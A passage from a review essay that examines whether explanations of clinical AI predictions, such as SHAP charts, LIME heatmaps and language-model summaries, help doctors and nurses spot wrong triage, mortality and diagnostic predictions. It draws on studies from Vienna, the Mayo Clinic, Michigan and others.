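| 19 | 3% | Back pain, middle triage category | Went home |
| 97 | 90% | Breathing rate 16, blood pressure 108/55 | Not stated |

The models were right about 78% of patients, so they would be right about all four patients in a random sample 37% of the time. All four examples could therefore be correct predictions by chance, without anyone hiding failures. But they don't show what the explanation of a wrong prediction looks like.

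The choice of patients is more striking in *Using Explainable AI to Cross-Validate Socio-economic Disparities Among Covid-19 Patient Mortality* (Shi, Rahman and colleagues, 2023), which explains the predictions for one patient who survived as predicted and one who died as predicted. The model predicted deaths from COVID-19 at five hospitals in Texas with 97% accuracy. Predicting that everyone would survive would have been just as accurate, because only 118 of the 3,674 visits in the test set ended in death. The model identified 3% of those deaths, or about three, so the patient who died is one of the very few whose deaths it predicted correctly.

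Other researchers choose their examples by score. *Uncovering Clinical Risk Factors and Predicting Severe COVID-19 Cases Using UK Biobank* shows explanations for the patients with the highest, median and lowest predicted risk in each group. This is a fair way to illustrate a model's behavior, but it finds errors only by chance. Some papers do explain errors. Shi and colleagues cite a COVID-19 mortality study by Booth and colleagues that used SHAP to show how five laboratory values produced both true positives and false negatives (patients who died after the model wrongly gave them low scores).

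### Reading two displays without the outcome

Neither Brown's paper nor Shi's traces an identified error from the inputs to the outcome. Their displays are still useful because a clinician has to read them without knowing the outcome, and we can ask what would have revealed the error if the prediction had been wrong.

If doctors had sent home the 97-year-old with a score of 90%, the score would have been falsely high. The bar for breathing rate does look odd, because it shows a rate of 16 pushing the score up. Brown and colleagues describe that rate as elevated, but it is normal for an adult. It was also the median among admitted patients in 2024, while the median among those who went home was 18. A clinician could reasonably object to the bar, but it would be a poor reason to reject the prediction. The patient is still 97 with a blood pressure of 108/55, and many patients with a breathing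 rate of 16 did need a bed.

Brown and colleagues found that their best model systematically overestimated the chance of admission. They corrected it with a formula that multiplies the log-odds of the score by 1.10 and subtracts 0.74. This model scored the first two patients in the table, and the formula reduces their scores from 85% to 77% and from 74% to 61%. A score of 50%, just enough for a flag, becomes 32%. No individual display could have revealed the problem, because the original bars would have added up to the inflated score. The researchers found it by comparing scores with outcomes across all 183,789 visits in the 2024 test data.

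In Shi and colleagues' paper, a 75-year-old man with a low predicted risk of death survived. His age, sex, postcode and Medicare insurance raised the prediction. His emergency visit, his arrival through the emergency room and the year, 2021, lowered it. The score would have been falsely low if he had died, as 115 other patients with low predictions did.

In this case the display contains an obvious clue, which is that none of the bars concerns his breathing or oxygen level. The model used only ten administrative and demographic inputs. The bar that lowers his predicted risk the most is for the type of visit. Shi and colleagues explain that hospitals admit the sicker patients, so inpatients die more often than people seen only in the emergency department. But this man is still waiting in the emergency room, and nobody has yet decided whether to admit him. As with asthma, the model has learned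 from what clinicians did with earlier patients, and its prediction is least reliable when they have to decide what to do with this one.

But the clue would appear on every emergency patient's display, and about 97% of the model's low predictions were correct. A doctor who overrode a prediction whenever this bar appeared would override right and wrong predictions at similar rates, so error discrimination would be close to zero. The bar is a good reason not to use the model at all, but it doesn't help the doctor pick out the patients who will die.

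The Mayo Clinic models have a milder version of the same problem. Their most influential input was the triage category, which a nurse assigns on arrival. If the nurse underestimates how ill a patient is, the score falls too, and the explanation lists her own judgement as a reason for the low score, which she may take as confirmation. The category also does little to separate patients who need admission from those who don't. In the 2024 data, 63% of admitted patients had been in the middle category, as had 66% of those who went home, so the fact that the 19-year-old was in it was hardly evidence either way.

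### Looking for instructive errors in chest X-rays

Shulha, Hovdebo and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, came closer to looking for wrong predictions that an explanation could account for. They worked with physicians in Montreal to design a tool for COVID-19. An existing neural network scored a chest X-ray for how much of the lungs looked diseased and how opaque those areas were. The tool used the total to classify the risk of admission to intensive care as low, medium or high, and a LIME heatmap showed which patches of the X-ray contributed to the score.

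Shulha and colleagues report that they had difficulty finding examples where the explanation clearly showed why the algorithm was wrong. They attribute this to their data, a public collection of 950 images from 472 patients, with many missing values. That is plausible, but a larger collection might not have solved the problem. If the heatmap highlights diseased lung and the patient then recovers without intensive care, the explanation is accurate and the error has another cause. The researchers don't report how many errors they examined, so we can't estimate how rare such examples are from their remark.

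Their first prototype produced a possible clue, because some of the patches that raised the severity score did not look diseased. Either LIME's explanations were inaccurate, or the network was relying on parts of the image that had nothing to do with COVID-19. A clinician would want to know about the second problem. The team treated the odd patches as a design problem and tuned LIME to fit the network more closely, hid every patch that lowered the score, and kept only the patches that accounted for 90% of it. The tuning was sensible, and early testers had found the full display confusing. But a doctor who suspects that a score is falsely high needs to see the evidence against it, which the new display hid.

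The five physicians who tried the finished prototype misunderstood what went into the severity score, which could matter more than the heatmap. The screen showed vital signs and laboratory values beside the X-ray, and the physicians assumed that the score included them, although pop-up text stated that it was based only on the X-ray. If a patient has a fairly clear X-ray but a dangerously low oxygen level, the score may be falsely low. A doctor who knows that the score excludes oxygen will raise the estimate, but one who thinks oxygen is already included may leave it alone to avoid counting the same finding twice.

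In the first two waves of the pandemic, hospitals had admitted many patients to intensive care as a precaution. The physicians also knew that this practice had since stopped, which could make scores falsely high. Shulha and colleagues had set their risk categories using admission rates from older data, and they acknowledge that this affects the predicted likelihood of admission. A heatmap of the patient's lungs would look the same before and after the change in policy.

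### Comparing explanations of right and wrong predictions

Comparing the explanations for all correct and incorrect predictions is better than picking examples. In *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) recommend this comparison as one of 14 items for researchers to check and report. For each of four groups (correct high, correct low, falsely high and falsely low predictions), researchers should record how often each input was a main contributor, along with its mean and standard deviation. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues warn that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap, even when their means differ.

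A feature can have different averages in right and wrong high-risk flags, yet overlap too much to help a clinician tell them apart. Suppose that lactate is the main contributor for patients above the threshold, and that it averages 4.5 in those who go on to deteriorate and 4.0 in those who do not, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. A large audit would easily detect this difference. If both groups follow a bell curve, the best rule using lactate alone is to override every flag where it is below 4.25. This catches 57% of the wrong predictions but also overturns 43% of the right ones, an error discrimination of 13 percentage points. If 63 of every 100 flags are right, as in the Mayo Clinic study, the clinician corrects 21 errors and creates 27. The two averages would have to be about 1.6 apart to reach a discrimination of 40 points.

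Some overlap between the explanations for right and wrong high-risk predictions is inevitable, because every patient above the threshold must have enough positive contributions to get there. The bars may still be shorter on average for falsely high predictions, but this could be because those patients had lower scores, which clinicians can see without an explanation. A stricter audit would account for this by comparing right and wrong predictions that had the same score.

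The checklist gives no figures for the overlap. On analysing main contributors, it cites *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024). That study's main result is how often explanations matched the recorded trigger of a patient's deterioration, rather than the overlap. Agreement ranged from 0.47 to 0.8.

An earlier version, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, sets out the method. The models used vital signs, demographic details and length of stay to predict whether an adult on an Australian hospital ward would trigger a red-flag alert in the next eight hours. The hospital's system recorded which measurement set off each alert, such as blood pressure or oxygen saturation. The researchers checked whether the input with the largest contribution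 was that measurement or something calculated from it. They tested two explanation methods, SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition, which traces a neural network's output back through its layers:

| Model and explanation method | Top input matched the trigger | Top input was administrative, such as length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% |
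| Neural network, Deep Taylor Decomposition | 73% | 2.7% |

Length of stay accounts for most of the difference between the rows. When the researchers excluded patients whose top input was administrative, agreement was between 75% and 80% for all three rows. A long stay is associated with a higher risk of deterioration, but it cannot match a trigger and is not something a clinician can treat.

All these figures come from correct predictions, so they can't show whether explanations of errors look different. The method wouldn't work for falsely high predictions, because no alert follows them, so there is no trigger to compare with the explanation. For falsely low predictions, researchers could check whether the measurement that triggered the alert that the model failed to predict had appeared on the display beforehand, and whether it had raised or lowered the score.

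Even when the prediction was right, the largest bar was for something other than the eventual trigger in roughly a quarter to a half of cases. A clinician who expects correct predictions to come with the right reason would therefore reject many correct predictions. However, vital signs depend on one another, so the bar and the trigger may sometimes have the same cause. For example, a bar for breathing rate may reflect the same failing lungs as an alert for low oxygen.

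The explanation a clinician sees also depends on the software. Brankovic and colleagues report that all the methods agreed on the top input for 84% of ward patients, on the top two for 20% and on the top three for less than 3%. The 84% figure seems inconsistent with the table, where length of stay and similar inputs rank first far more often for one model than for another. Whether or not that figure is right, a suspicious second or third input may appear on one system's display but not on another's for the same patient.

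In the 2024 version, Brankovic and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment but may help troubleshoot models. That fits the asthma case, where the people who used the information were developers.

### Written explanations of mortality scores

A language model can turn a list of inputs into a paragraph of clinical reasoning, which might make errors in the reasoning easier to spot. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, tried this with a model that predicted deaths among intensive care patients. They chose 38 patients with low, intermediate and high predicted risks and generated two explanations for each, one from a single prompt and the other from four steps in which the language model interpreted the data, applied clinical guidelines, considered possible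 causes and wrote a summary.

The study does not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. An explanation scores well on its "direction consistency" measure if it points towards the risk label that the mortality model predicted, whatever happened to the patient. This measure could easily be mistaken for accuracy, but if the model wrongly predicts survival, a explanation of why the patient will survive still scores well.

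Among the 14 patients for whom the researchers also had SHAP results, the language model's explanations matched the predicted label in 13 cases with the single prompt and 11 with the four-step version. The four disagreements could have served as useful warnings if the mortality model was wrong about those patients, but would have been false alarms if it was right. The published averages do not show which they were, and four explanations would be too few to show whether disagreement reliably signals an error.

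The written explanations were also a poor guide to what had driven the score. The researchers compared the factors in each text with the three largest SHAP contributions, dividing the number of shared factors by the number of distinct factors across both lists. Two lists of three that shared one factor would score 0.2. The average was 0.17 for the single prompt and 0.08 for the four-step version, although the four-step version referred to guidelines much more often. A clinician who found a flaw in one of these explanations would often be criticising reasoning that had played no part in the prediction. The language model was a small one that runs on a local computer. A stronger one might do better, but the same data would be missing. After the researchers removed implausible values, lactate was missing for 81.5% of test patients and temperature for 93.4%.

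### Hindsight and selection

A single well-documented case can prove that a clue to an error was visible. The asthma rule proves this for a whole model, and a report of one patient with a wrong score and an absurd bar in the feature chart would prove it for an individual prediction. Such reports can't show how often clinicians would benefit, however many there are, because that depends on how often wrong predictions come with a visible clue and how often right predictions come with one that looks just as suspicious.

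The second rate may be high. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes how Stenwig and colleagues compared several models that predicted deaths in intensive care. The effects of individual inputs conflicted with common medical theory in multiple cases, even in models that were good at ranking patients by risk. Brown and colleagues likewise found that some inputs pushed their admission scores in directions that were hard to explain. If odd bars are common in accurate models, clinicians who override the score whenever they see one will do more harm than good.

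Knowing the outcome makes clues seem more obvious than they were. If we learn that the 97-year-old went home, the bar for a normal breathing rate looks like the obvious clue. If we learn instead that the patient needed a bed, we are more likely to notice the low blood pressure and think the explanation was sound. Even reviewers who try to ignore the outcome usually know that something went wrong, because that is why they opened the record.

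Researchers can avoid both problems by mixing right and wrong predictions with similar scores, hiding the outcomes, and asking clinicians which predictions they would reject. They need about 96 wrong predictions to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, how often clinicians catch them, and a similar number of right ones to estimate how often clinicians reject those by mistake.

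## Triage experiments comparing scores with and without explanations

In the Vienna triage experiment, physicians recalled trusting the system more when it explained its advice, but they did not follow that advice more closely. In other experiments, explanations increased agreement with a model. These results do not show whether clinicians caught more errors, because the researchers did not separate good advice from bad. A small British study included two wrong recommendations, but its design makes the result hard to interpret.

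### The Vienna experiment

Laxar and colleagues ran their experiment between December 2021 and June 2022 with 21 residents and 11 staff physicians. Each physician had four hours to work alone through the 59 patients' paper records, estimating each patient's survival before and after seeing the computed figure. The researchers did not say how scarce intensive care beds were.

The score was the same whether or not physicians also saw a chart of the factors that influenced it. It was calculated with a formula based on the 4C score, a published method for estimating the risk of death in hospital patients with COVID-19. The experiment randomized which physicians saw the chart for each patient, so about 16 physicians judged each patient with it and 16 without it. This makes the experiment a good test of the chart's effect.

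The explanation chart did not significantly change how much weight participants gave the advice (0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without, p = 0.115). However, Laxar and colleagues designed the experiment to detect a difference of 0.2, so they could have missed a smaller one.

The advice itself did change the physicians' survival estimates. Their first estimates were on average about 16 percentage points away from the computed figure, and their second estimates were about 5 points closer. Even a small shift in a physician's estimate can change who gets a bed. In the statistical model that Laxar and colleagues fitted to the admission choices, each extra point of estimated survival multiplied the odds of intensive care by 1.16, so a 4-point rise would lift a patient's chance of getting a bed from 50% to about 64%.

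The chart's values were random, and physicians changed their answers about as much with the chart as without it. They may have ignored it, or it may have persuaded some physicians and put off others, so that the effects cancelled out. Laxar and colleagues found in the final questionnaire that physicians had questioned some of the factors, and suggest that this made them more sceptical of the advice.

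Designers hope clinicians will doubt a risk estimate when the reasons given for it look odd. But in this experiment, the explanation chart was as likely to look odd beside a good estimate as beside a bad one, so doubting an estimate because its chart looked odd could not help clinicians tell bad estimates from good ones.

Because the chart's values were random, the Vienna experiment measured only the effect of showing physicians a chart, which limits how far its result applies to real systems. An accurate SHAP chart might have influenced physicians more, because its reasons would have matched what they saw in the records, or less in cases where the model had relied on a feature that made no clinical sense.

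The researchers expected tired physicians to rely more on the advice. They made the work repetitive and reminded the physicians of the time limit. The median time per patient fell from 198 seconds for the first patient to 152 for the last, but weight on advice did not change during the session or with the time of day. This is mildly reassuring, although a session of about three hours is a poor substitute for the end of a night shift.

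Physicians also had a fair idea of how much the advice had influenced them. Those who reported more influence had moved further towards the advice (a correlation of 0.81). They may be worse at judging the effect of an explanation. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a drug-dosing experiment with 86 intensive care doctors, found no correlation between how useful the doctors said the explanations were and whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions.

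### Whether the advice improved the estimates

Laxar and colleagues do not compare the physicians' estimates with whether the patients survived, so it is unclear whether moving towards the advice made the estimates better or worse.

Suppose a physician puts a patient's chance of survival at 40%, sees a model's estimate of 70%, and settles on 50%. A common scoring method counts survival as 1 and death as 0, then squares the difference between the estimate and the outcome. Lower scores are better. If the patient survives, the physician's score improves from 0.36 to 0.25. If the patient dies, it worsens from 0.16 to 0.25. The weight on advice, which is the fraction of the gap that the physician moved toward the model's estimate, is 0.33 in both cases.

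Looking up the patients' outcomes would not be enough to check the physicians' estimates. The physicians estimated each patient's chance of survival *with* intensive care, but the records came from patients on an ordinary ward. If a patient stayed on the ward and died, we do not learn whether intensive care would have saved them. The same problem arose with the asthma patients, whose recorded survival depended on the treatment they had received. Checking the estimates would require patients who did go to intensive care, and they may differ from the patients whom doctors kept on the ward.

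### Explanations that increased agreement

Explanations can change what clinicians do. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, describe an experiment by Hur and colleagues (2025) with 63 surgeons and physicians, a large group for a field in which most studies have fewer than 25 clinicians. The task was ordering blood for chest surgery, not triage. A model predicted how much blood each patient would need, and the clinicians judged written cases in three formats:

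- the prediction alone
- the prediction with a SHAP display of the three most influential inputs
- the prediction with the SHAP display and a clinical explanation

Trust, satisfaction and acceptance were significantly higher with the clinical explanation than with the other two formats. This differs from the Vienna result, perhaps because these explanations were genuine, or because a clinical explanation is more persuasive than a chart.

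A clinical explanation can also contain medical reasoning that the bars lack, which might help a surgeon notice a mistake. But the same reasoning can make a mistake more convincing. For example, if the model predicts one unit of blood for a patient who will need four, a good explanation could persuade the surgeon to accept the prediction. Gambetti and colleagues mention no deliberately wrong predictions and report only overall acceptance, so their account does not show which effect was larger.

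The survey also covers a study by Jung and colleagues (2025) on predicting how long patients would stay in intensive care. After seeing explanations, clinicians moved closer to the model's predictions but did not fully adopt them. As in Vienna, this shift may or may not have been an improvement.

A study by Brennan and colleagues (2019) comes closer to measuring whether judgement improved. Physicians assessed the risk of complications after surgery for eight to ten patients, using a system that showed the three inputs that had contributed most to each prediction. Their classification of patients improved by a net 12% for acute kidney injury and 16% for admission to intensive care. A net reclassification figure normally subtracts changes in the wrong direction from changes in the right one, so it takes outcomes into account. However, the physicians apparently saw the predictions and the inputs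 together, so good predictions alone could have produced the whole improvement.

### Agreement with sepsis predictions

In *Evaluating Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations on Clinical Machine Learning Classification Models*, Kumarakulasinghe, Blomberg and colleagues (2020) tested LIME on a model that predicted sepsis. According to Gambetti and colleagues, physicians saw LIME's explanation only after saying whether they agreed with each prediction and ranking the features they considered most important. The physicians agreed with the model in 87% of cases, and LIME matched at least two of their chosen features in 69%. While 78% of the physicians were satisfied with the explanations, inconsistencies in LIME limited their trust.

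The physicians gave their verdicts before they saw the explanations, so the explanations cannot have affected the 87% agreement rate. The rate also doesn't measure how well the physicians caught errors. Suppose the model was right about 90 of 100 patients and the physicians disagreed with it about 13. Agreement would be 87% whether they caught all ten errors and wrongly rejected three correct predictions, or missed all ten errors and rejected 13 correct predictions. Error discrimination would be 97 percentage points in the first case and −14 in the second.

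The 69% is also hard to interpret because some matches happen by chance. If a physician and LIME each picked three features at random from the same list of ten, they would share at least two 18% of the time, and half the time if the list had only six.

Even a genuine match shows only that the model gives weight to the same things the physician considers important, and both can be wrong, for example when lactate is high for a harmless reason. The overall match rate also does not show whether mismatches were more common among wrong predictions than right ones.

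### Two patients whom the model would have sent home

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, deliberately included errors in their study. They tested CORONET, a tool that helps staff decide whether to admit patients who have both cancer and COVID-19. It scores each patient from 0 to 3, and recommends discharge for scores below 1.0 and admission for scores above 1.0.

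Twenty-three health professionals decided what to do with ten invented patients, always in the same order. For the first five, they saw only the score and the recommendation. For the last five, they also saw a SHAP bar chart and a plot of earlier patients' scores, coloured by each patient's outcome.

The tool considers only how severe the COVID-19 is likely to be. Wysocki and colleagues therefore included one patient in each half whom it would send home but who needed admission because of cancer treatment:

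| | Daniel | Christine |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Score only | Score, SHAP chart and plot of earlier patients |
| Reason to admit | Kidney problems and tumour lysis syndrome (dying cancer cells releasing their contents into the blood) after chemotherapy | Recent chemotherapy |
| Staff who overrode the discharge | 8 of 23 (35%) | 12 of 23 (52%) |

Staff made the correct decision about 87% or 88% of the time when the tool was right, so they overrode roughly 12% of its correct recommendations. If that rate was the same in both halves of the study, error discrimination was about 22 percentage points with the score alone and 40 with the explanation.

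The difference amounts to only four people, although it looks like the result designers want. With these totals, the evidence would be strongest if everyone who admitted Daniel also admitted Christine, and four others admitted only Christine. Even then, if each of those four had been equally likely to admit only Daniel or only Christine, all four would have made the same choice one time in eight.

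The two patients also had different problems, and Christine always came later. Wysocki and colleagues consider the ten cases similarly difficult, but responses to two similarly difficult cases can easily differ by four people out of 23. If the explanation did help, we don't know which part helped. The plot showed several earlier patients who had died despite scores low enough for discharge, which could have made staff warier even without the SHAP bars.

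Wysocki and colleagues conclude that staff relied too heavily on the tool with both displays, because these two cases had the lowest share of correct decisions. They do not attribute the difference between the displays to the explanation. Their conclusion is plausible, but staff did not record a decision before seeing the recommendation, so some might have discharged Daniel even without advice. Nine of the 23 staff also finished the questionnaire in under 15 minutes, spending less than six minutes in total on the ten patients.

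The time that staff spent on each case suggests another way in which an explanation could affect error-catching:

| Median time per case | Followed the tool | Overrode the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Score with explanation | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

Wysocki and colleagues suggest that explanations reassured staff who already agreed with the tool and made those who disagreed think for longer. Reassurance would let errors through, while longer thought might catch some. But staff had more practice by the second half, which could also explain why they agreed more quickly. Overrides may have taken longer only because people who read a case slowly were more likely to notice the chemotherapy.

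*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) offers more direct evidence that an explanation can take attention away from checking. Participants in this experiment accepted or rejected an AI system's advice about nurses' shifts while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. When the advice came with an explanation, they spent more time looking at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding on. They valued the explanations but accepted about as much advice as they did without them. In triage, the equivalent would be a doctor reading the bars instead of the notes, where the seizure or the chemotherapy is recorded. Doctors may be more careful, though, because the stakes are much higher in triage than in scheduling.

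### Experiments with nurses

Nurses do much of the sorting in triage, and several recent studies that include them have looked at attitudes or understanding. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* examines whether emergency nurses are willing to use AI triage. It proposes that nurses who find the system's reasons clear will feel more positive about using it, but a positive attitude doesn't show whether they would notice a wrong triage category.

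Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, tested whether clinicians can read SHAP values. They showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians ("providers") a sepsis tool with and without SHAP values, using data from real patients. Participants interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments and said in all 240 that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm had produced its result. All 30 preferred the version with SHAP. Clinicians must read an explanation correctly before they can use it to catch errors. If they miss errors with a display like this one, the likely reason is that the values do not make the error visible, or that the clinicians do not act on what they see.

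Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured whether clinicians caught errors but did not compare explanations. They gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short invented cases each. Every case came with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and the researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct.

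They rejected 50% of the wrong recommendations and 16.5% of the right ones, an error discrimination of 33.5 points. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Without them, the figure would be between 30 and 40 points, depending on which recommendations the missing answers were for.

Participants' trust was about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale for wrong recommendations, so they sensed the errors to some extent. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Trust ratings alone would have overstated how well these clinicians caught errors.

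If a model were wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients, clinicians who overrode it at the same rates would correct 50 errors and overturn about 150 correct recommendations. They would probably not override such a model at those rates, though. The recommendations in the experiment were wrong more than half the time and participants received feedback after every case, so they had good reason to become suspicious.

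### An error-catching version of the Vienna experiment

The Vienna design already has two features that an error-catching experiment needs. Physicians gave an estimate before they saw the advice, and the study randomized whether they saw an explanation for each patient. Wysocki and colleagues' study had neither feature, so we can learn little from its two wrong recommendations about whether explanations help clinicians catch errors.

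The main changes would be to the patients and the advice. The researchers would choose patients whose outcomes they knew, take their scores from a real model, and generate SHAP charts for those scores. They would also set a threshold for counting each prediction as right or wrong, and include enough falsely low and falsely high predictions to report the two separately. The model's own errors would be better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. Physicians should not get feedback that they would never get on a ward, because it could teach them how often the model is wrong.

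The researchers would then compare how well physicians tell wrong predictions from right ones with and without the chart. For example, physicians might override 40% of wrong predictions and 20% of right ones without it. If they override 30% and 10% with it, the chart has made them more accepting of predictions but no better at telling which were wrong. If they override 55% and 20% with it, the chart has helped them catch errors.

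This comparison needs a lot of data. Suppose a quarter of the predictions are wrong, and physicians without the chart override 40% of the wrong ones and 20% of the rest, which gives an error discrimination of 20 points. With the 1,888 judgements that Laxar and colleagues collected, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the chart's effect only if the chart raised error discrimination to about 34 points. This calculation treats every judgement as independent, but the same physicians and patients appear many times, so the effect would probably have to be larger still. Wysocki and colleagues had 46 judgements of wrong advice in total.

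*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment with clinicians that varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct. Explanations improved overall performance, defined as agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. This combined score could have risen simply because clinicians accepted more of the correct recommendations. The review also lists the study among those linking reliance on AI to problems such as over-reliance and confirmation bias.

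## Experiments that gave clinicians deliberately wrong predictions

In experiments that gave clinicians deliberately wrong predictions or recommendations, explanations mostly failed to limit the damage from these errors. Heatmaps recovered little of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw a biased model's predictions, and written explanations sometimes seemed to make wrong advice more persuasive. The best results came from chest X-rays, where a heatmap and a written explanation together helped clinicians as long as the explanations for correct advice were better than those for wrong advice.

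### A biased model for respiratory failure

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that review offers any protection against a biased model.

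Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read vignettes about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure (when the lungs cannot supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide). Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) had caused the respiratory failure.

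The clinicians read two vignettes without any AI input, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. For six more, they also saw a model's score for each of the three diagnoses. Three of these six used a standard model, which was reasonably accurate, and three used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the scores alone (231 people) or with heatmaps on the X-rays (226 people). The Hospitalist reports that in a ninth vignette, the help came from a hypothetical colleague.

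The changes from baseline, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Model | Scores alone | Scores with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not reduce the harm. A gain of 7.2 points would have recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss, so the trial rules out anything close to a full recovery but not a partial one.

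Clinicians were slightly more accurate with heatmaps for both models. If the heatmaps had only made them more willing to accept the model's predictions, their accuracy should have risen with the standard model and fallen with the biased one. So there is no sign here that heatmaps made wrong predictions more convincing, and it is still possible that they helped clinicians catch slightly more errors.

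The biased model lowered accuracy much more than the standard model raised it, so the overall effect depends on how often predictions are biased. On these estimates, a model that showed only scores would lower average accuracy if its predictions were biased for more than about 20% of patients (2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)). With heatmaps, the threshold would be about 33%. The difference between these thresholds could easily be due to chance, but either way a hospital might gain more from withholding unreliable predictions than from explaining them.

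The average loss of 11.3 points may also understate how much accuracy fell on the diagnosis that the model was biased about. The Hospitalist describes accuracy as the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments, so it covers all three diagnoses. Each biased model was biased about only one of them, according to a copy of the trial's registration, BiotechHunter's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*. If clinicians judged the other two as well as before, their accuracy on the affected diagnosis fell by about 34 points.

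The researchers first posted the registration in October 2023, nine months after the survey closed (trials.co's copy, 2023). Late registration is usually suspect because researchers can choose their main outcome after seeing the data. It matters less here because they hypothesized in the registration (Veeva's copy) that heatmaps would help clinicians recover part of their performance, and they reported that this had not clearly happened.

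### How visible the faults were

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for every patient aged 80 or over. Another predicted a high likelihood of heart failure for every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more.

Jabbour and colleagues trained a model to predict age, which affects bone density, and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Anyone who knew how to read the heatmap could see the fault. In an example from the University of Michigan, the colour lies over the bones of the chest and spine instead of the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

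Many participants may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and that only 31.6% had used clinical decision support before. A clinician who sees colour on the spine has to know that the colour marks what the model used, realise that bones don't indicate pneumonia, and then discard the score. They could easily stop after the first step and attribute the odd colours to a software quirk. Some people in the dog-breed experiments also noticed that a heatmap highlighted the wrong thing and still recommended the classifier.

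A warning or some training might therefore have improved the results. But the trial tested the heatmaps on clinicians who were roughly as prepared as typical hospital staff, which is the fairer test of a safeguard that is supposed to work without special preparation.

The heatmaps appeared only when the model scored a diagnosis above 50 out of 100. The age and weight faults both pushed scores up, like falsely high risk predictions in triage, so clinicians could see an explanation of the mistake. If the model had wrongly given pneumonia a score of 10, clinicians would have had no heatmap to inspect. The trial therefore doesn't show whether explanations help with falsely low predictions.

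### Would a list of measurements have worked better?

Risk scores for deterioration usually come with a list of vital signs and laboratory values instead of a heatmap. A list would have made the model's faulty reliance on age easier to recognize, because clinicians would have seen a bar labelled "age" instead of having to work out why the heatmap highlighted bones.

But it might also have made the fault harder to object to. Colour on the spine is plainly irrelevant to pneumonia, whereas a bar showing that old age raised the risk looks medically reasonable, as does one showing that obesity raised the risk of heart failure. The models were wrong because they gave these facts far too much weight, so the clue would have been the length of the bar. If age added 3.0 to the log-odds of pneumonia and breathing rate added 0.3, a doctor might well find that absurd. But if age added 1.0 when it should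 have added 0.5, the doctor would need to know the right figure to notice the error, and few doctors know such figures.

Predictions were also easier to check in the X-ray task than in triage, because a clinician who doubts a pneumonia score can look for signs of pneumonia on the X-ray.

So the result for heatmaps shouldn't be applied directly to feature lists. Lists may work better for catching faults that reverse an input's usual meaning, such as asthma lowering the risk of death, and worse for catching faults that exaggerate a real effect. An experiment on antidepressant recommendations is closer to triage displays because it used items from the patient's history as explanations.

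### Wrong antidepressants with four reasons attached

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experienced specialists had scored 24 drugs for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0). A clinician's accuracy was the average score of the drugs they chose.

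Everyone worked through 17 scenarios in random order. Five had no recommendation. The other 12 had one that supposedly came from a machine-learning model, although the researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made four of the 12 wrong. They also varied what came with the recommendation:

- no explanation
- a "placebo" stating only that recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes
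- four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction
- prescribing rules from two specialists, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia

Without a recommendation, clinicians scored 0.357. With one, they scored:

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
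| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

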